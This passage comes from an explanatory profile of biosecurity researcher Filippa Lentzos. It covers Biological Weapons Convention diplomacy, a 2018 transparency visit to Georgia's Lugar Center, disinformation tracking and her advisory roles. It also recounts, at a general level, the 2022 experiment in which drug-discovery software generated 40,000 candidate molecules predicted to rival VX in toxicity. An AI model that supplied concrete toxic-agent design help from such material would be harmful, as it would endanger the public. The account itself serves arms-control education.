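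That membership is also a weakness of the plan, because the states most willing to join tend to be those that already have good rules, while many of the new laboratories will be in countries that do not. The plan is clearly second best to a global agreement, but a small group could still set a standard that others later copy, especially if research funders or journals in the member states insist on it. Lentzos has long favoured this kind of mimetic regulation.

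### The drug-discovery experiment

Lentzos's best-known work on AI is about chemicals rather than pathogens. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, held one of its regular conferences on how new technology might affect weapons control. The organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to discuss how someone might misuse such tools. The company's scientists had hardly considered the question before. To prepare, they began a thought experiment about their own software, which turned into a real computer test.

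In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 candidate molecules that met the test's criteria. It predicted that some would be at least as toxic as the nerve agent VX. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so it is not known how many would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all.

Lentzos described the episode in a short paper with Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in March 2022. The company ran the software, and Lentzos presumably contributed on security and governance, her field, which the company's scientists admitted they had neglected. King's announcement called the paper a "wake-up call" for people who use AI to discover drugs.

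Critics objected that designing a poison is not the main obstacle to using one. The chemist Derek Lowe, who blogs about drug discovery for *Science*, pointed out that someone who wants a nerve agent does not need a new one, because the known ones are terrible enough. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without dying, store it and deliver it. Lentzos had made a similar argument about synthetic biology in 2014.

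The objection is a good one against reading the paper as proof that AI had made chemical attacks easy. It is weaker against the paper's other point, that a company could work with such software for years without seriously considering its misuse. Lentzos had long made this complaint about biologists, and in this paper the scientists acknowledged that it was true of them.

The obstacles may also shrink. In the 2022 interview, Lentzos mentioned "cloud labs", companies whose automated machines run experiments that customers submit from a laptop. The companies say they work only with trusted partners, but she expected them to want a larger market.

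In July 2022 the four authors published a follow-up in the same journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, which presented the episode as an opportunity to educate scientists about misuse. The work also led to a White House briefing, which is unusual for a three-page paper.

Lentzos told The Biologist that software which finds drugs suited to people with particular genes could, in principle, be used to find compounds that harm them instead, but she called such a weapon "an extreme worst-case scenario". She was more worried about governments using genetic data for surveillance, which she said was already happening. She gave the example of China collecting genetic data from Tibetans and Uighurs as a means of social control.

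### AI since 2025

In 2021 Lentzos said she looked "a little bit" at artificial intelligence. Her King's profile now lists the security and governance of AI and new life science technologies among her main research subjects. Her recent public work on AI has come largely through the WHO advisory group on responsible life science that she chairs. Participants at the 2025 meeting with publishers, for example, counted AI among the challenges of governing dual-use research.

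In November 2025 she announced that the advisory group had also prepared a report on the convergence of AI and biotechnology. The group's official WHO page, *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, did not list the report in May 2026. The page also omits the report of the publishers' meeting, so the AI report may have appeared elsewhere, but its recommendations do not seem to be publicly available.

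## What has she done in treaty diplomacy and government advice?

Much of Lentzos's work outside the university is about how BWC members can judge one another's compliance. Inspectors can count warheads to check compliance with a nuclear treaty, but counting is much less useful in biology because microbes multiply and a small building can produce a dangerous quantity of them.

Because the ban depends on intent, Lentzos thinks states should help others judge their intentions by being open in several ways at once. Her 2019 report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime*, sorts the available tools into three layers. Articles IV to VII of the treaty legally require members to pass national laws, consult one another about problems, cooperate with any Security Council investigation and help the victims of an attack.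 The confidence-building measures are only politically binding. Anything further, such as inviting foreigners to visit a laboratory, is voluntary.

The legally binding articles have settled very few disputes. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an investigation of itself or an ally, which is probably why nobody requested one after a suspicious anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. In 1997 the Cuban government accused the United States of spreading an insect that had badly damaged Cuba's potato crop. BWC members held a formal consultation, and most were satisfied with how it went, but they never decided whether the accusation was true.

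Traditional inspections have a mixed record. In the early 1990s Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed after three rounds without establishing whether Russia was complying. UN inspectors in Iraq were able to tell weapons work from peaceful research, though they had far stronger powers than most states would ever grant. Their success is still a reason not to take too literally the claim by Lentzos's team that Cold War tools are out of date.

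### Getting states to declare more

BWC members adopted the confidence-building measures in 1986 as a stopgap until they had a verification system, which never came. They expanded the declaration forms in 1991 and have made only small changes since. No more than half of the members submitted them in any year up to 2018. Only 30 had made their declarations public by the 2016 review conference, one of the meetings members hold roughly every five years to assess the treaty.

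Lentzos has been trying to improve the measures for most of her career. In *Reaching a Tipping Point* (2008), she welcomed an unexpected rise in attention to them at that December's treaty meeting. Before the 2011 review conference, she argued that members should periodically go through the declarations together and that people outside government should take part. She later added that preparing the declarations is useful domestically, because ministries have to find out what their laboratories are doing, and that a complete declaration sets an example for other states.

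*BWC confidence-building measures*, which drew on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, identified low participation, doubts about accuracy, little analysis and restricted access. Lentzos had complained of much the same faults, so the tipping point she hoped for in the title of her 2008 work does not seem to have come.

Lentzos's most ambitious proposal, in *3D BIO* (2015), was for states with biodefence programmes or BSL-4 laboratories to form a voluntary group and "declare, document and demonstrate" their compliance. They would reaffirm the ban on biological weapons, record how they enforce it, and regularly visit one another's laboratories. She chose these states because biodefence is where permitted work could most quickly become prohibited work, and because they have few enough sites to make visits affordable. They would start small, learn what worked, and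 eventually write it into a binding agreement.

Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc made up mostly of developing countries, consider the treaty so defective that only a binding mechanism would fix it. Lentzos's own history for UNIDIR also contains some evidence against a step-by-step approach. Many members held practice visits while negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the results did not persuade the states that opposed visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. A voluntary group can at least start without its opponents' permission, but the laboratories it opens to visitors will mostly be ones that few people suspected.

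### The NGO Coordinator and the treaty talks

Lentzos has been the BWC's NGO Coordinator since 2017. Universities, research institutes and campaign groups can attend the treaty's public meetings and address the delegates, but they have no vote. The coordinator connects them with the diplomats and UN staff who run the meetings, and helps organise their statements. The job gives her regular access to delegations but no formal say in what they agree, and they do much of the difficult negotiating in private.

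Those delegations are now close to either an agreement or a serious failure. The 2022 review conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty, including its arrangements for transparency, verification and scientific advice. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) states that 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report had provisional agreement after the August 2026 session. Delegates had settled the passage on confidence-building measures and most of the list of topics for future verification talks.

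The talks are further from success than that percentage suggests, because no paragraph commits any state until every state accepts the whole report, and delegates had left some of the hardest questions until last. They still disagreed about sanctions, export restrictions, whether verification arrangements could be legally binding, and which later decisions would need consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States also resisted some of the wording. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement the whole process could implode.

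Lentzos also co-wrote *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a coordinated strategy to bring scientists and security officials together in support of the treaty.

### Two days in a Georgian laboratory

In November 2018 Lentzos took part in a visit to the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, the kind of visit she had been recommending. The center, a public health laboratory that opened in 2013, diagnoses infections and keeps Georgia's national collection of bacteria and viruses. Its highest-containment rooms are BSL-3. A US Army research institute is a tenant and had nine military staff there at the time. In October 2018 a Russian commander, Igor Kirillov, alleged that illegal experiments at the laboratory had killed more than 73 people in 2015 and 2016. Amiran Gamkrelidze, the head of Georgia's disease control centre,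 called the allegations slander, Agenda.ge reported in *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center*.

Georgia had already invited every BWC member to visit. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) listed 19 representatives of 17 states, plus one person each from the European Union's diplomatic service, the treaty's support unit and King's. Civil.ge's *Foreign Experts* also reported 22 people and 17 countries. Lentzos told The Biologist in 2022 that experts had come from 20 states, but she was probably thinking of the limit of 20 visitors.

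She was there as an independent expert from civil society. More than a dozen journalists turned up to the opening briefing, which surprised most of the visitors. The visiting officials declined to speak without approval from their capitals, but Lentzos was not under any government's instructions and gave an impromptu press conference.

Over two days the visitors toured the laboratories, questioned staff and asked to see documents such as sample forms and the minutes of the biosafety committee. Four of them, who had to prove previous BSL-3 experience, spent three hours inside the BSL-3 suite. The others looked through the warehouses, the incinerator and the offices that the Americans used. The team found that the floor space, staff and pathogens matched Georgia's declarations, and concluded that it had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The visitors had no serious disagreements,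 but they spent nearly three hours on the report's 11 paragraphs because they knew how governments would use it.

This is good evidence of what the building contained in November 2018, but much weaker evidence of what happened there in 2015 and 2016 or of what anyone might do there later. The hosts had months to prepare and could decide case by case what to show, although the team believed it had seen everything. Lentzos noted that such a visit is no substitute for verification. In *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger* (2018), she nevertheless called the Russian charges unfounded. That goes a little beyond the team's finding, but it is fair, because a government that alleges 73 deaths should supply evidence.

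The visit did not satisfy Russia. Georgia's foreign ministry recalled that Moscow had rejected its 2018 invitation and dismissed the exercise as a propaganda seminar, according to Civil.ge's *Tbilisi Decries Russian Disinformation over Lugar Research Center*. Caucasus Watch's *Russia expresses concerns over Lugar Center* reported that Russia later said its experts would come only if they could enter every laboratory building, including the American premises. The 2018 team had already been inside the American laboratory.

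BWC members, including Russia and China, discussed the visit in Geneva. One criticism was that such visits lacked a robust method and could reach politically motivated conclusions. Lentzos instead wanted them to be less formal, because she thought formal interviews, written questions and requests for map coordinates made a friendly visit look like an inspection. Dropping these would probably encourage more states to host visits, but it would also make the findings easier to dismiss.

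### Disinformation

The Georgian case led to Lentzos's work on disinformation. In her 2018 article, she suggested that Russia's campaign had grown in response to scrutiny of its part in chemical weapons attacks, and that Russia probably also wanted to discredit Western influence. Her account of the motive is plausible, but the visitors saw nothing in Tbilisi that could confirm it.

Lentzos told The Biologist that people who run disinformation campaigns often put out many versions of events to leave the public confused and distrustful, without caring whether anyone believes a particular one. She said false claims during the COVID-19 pandemic led some people to refuse treatment or seek the wrong one, and others to attack medical staff. She thinks researchers have to show people how the campaigns work as well as correct the facts.

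By 2022 she was seeing the same kind of allegation about laboratories in Ukraine. Russia took that complaint through the BWC's procedures, first to a consultation among members and then to the Security Council, which did not support it. *Diplomacy disrupted*, a study of recordings, transcripts and documents from the 2022 review conference, found that discussion of Russia's false allegations took up more than three hours and contributed to a stunted final document. Three hours is a small part of a conference of nearly three weeks, but the damage to the document was more serious. The consensus rule allows a single state to cause such damage.

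This is an awkward problem for Lentzos's approach to the treaty, because openness reassures only those willing to judge it in good faith. A government that wants to raise doubts can ignore a visit or complain that the visitors didn't see every room.

Her more recent projects deal with the disinformation campaigns themselves. On 20 October 2025, King's researchers launched a tracker for disinformation about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Comparing many cases this way could reveal the methods they share, which she said the public needed to see. During his visit to Kyiv in August 2025, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed a King's project against disinformation about weapons of mass destruction. Another project, also with Canadian support, works with Indigenous and regional partners to examine how false health claims spread in the Canadian Arctic.

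### Advising the WHO, the UN and governments

Lentzos sits on two WHO advisory groups. She has chaired the one on the responsible use of the life sciences and dual-use research, probably since about the start of 2024. It advises the WHO on encouraging useful research while limiting misuse and accidents. She is a member of the other, the Health Security Interface group, which covers matters involving both health and security services, such as a suspected deliberate outbreak.

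Before that, she belonged to a working group that contributed to the WHO's global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, published in September 2022. Over several rounds of discussion, the group set out principles for safe research, tools for managing biorisks, and the duties of scientists, their institutions, funders and publishers. Governments are not required to follow the framework.

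She is also on the roster of experts for the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism, through which the UN can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The mechanism dates from the late 1980s and is separate from the BWC. When Lentzos described it in 2019, no Secretary-General had used it for a biological incident, so her role is best understood as a standby one.

She is one of the British government's "champions of science" on the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council. She has also worked with the government on the safe development of engineering biology, a field that includes synthetic biology.

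Her newest post is on the Life Sciences Expert Advisory Council of Health Emergency Readiness Canada, a federal body. The council first met in Ottawa on 15 June 2026. According to King's College London's *King's biosecurity expert appointed to advise Canada on life sciences* (2026), its remit includes research, capacity to manufacture products such as vaccines, supply chains and emerging threats, and the government can ask members for rapid advice in an emergency. Members speak for themselves, not for their employers. The council is also supposed to help Canada's life sciences industry grow, which may sometimes conflict with the caution Lentzos usually recommends.

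As well as advising governments, Lentzos criticises them in her column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2018, for example, she and Jeremy Littlewood questioned the purpose of Prepare, a DARPA biodefence programme. As an editor of *BioSocieties*, she helps decide which social research on the life sciences gets published, though this work affects scholars more than ministers.

### Has she changed policy?

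King's College London (2022) claimed that her team's research had shaped the agenda of high-level international discussions and helped strengthen the BWC's working practices. King's has a reason to put this strongly, because British universities receive some of their public funding according to the impact of their research. It also quoted a former British disarmament ambassador in Geneva, who said that experts and diplomats both respected her and that she could "translate" between them. That is good evidence of her standing, but the ambassador did not name a decision she had changed.

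Official bodies fairly clearly want Lentzos's analysis on the record. Georgia submitted her independent account of the Lugar visit as an official BWC working paper, and the UN's disarmament institute published her study of compliance. But Georgia had an obvious interest in circulating a favourable report, and neither document committed a government to adopting her proposals.

Her 2015 plan for visits is probably the best test of her influence on governments. In August 2016 Germany opened a military biodefence laboratory in Munich to 20 international experts. UNIDIR's *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (2024) lists non-governmental experts among the participants and greater confidence in compliance as the main aim, which is close to what Lentzos had proposed 16 months before the visit. However, France had suggested peer review in 2011 and tried it in 2013, and the United States had shown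 ambassadors around its biodefence campus at Fort Detrick in 2012. Lentzos acknowledged that she was building on such efforts, and credited Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London policy institute, with the original idea for her paper. The permanent group of states she wanted does not appear to exist. She more likely developed and publicised an existing idea than persuaded governments to adopt a new one.

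Her contribution to the WHO framework is easier to establish because she helped prepare its content. The framework's emphasis on funders, institutions and publishers also resembles the chain of checks she described in 2007. But she was one of many contributors, and others had reached similar conclusions.

Lentzos's link to the current treaty text is even weaker. In August 2026, delegates settled a passage on confidence-building measures that balances changes to the declarations with other voluntary steps. She has long favoured both, but a Peruvian facilitator put the compromise together from governments' competing proposals, and nothing in the session record connects it to her. Canada's council has existed only since June, so it is too early to look for results.
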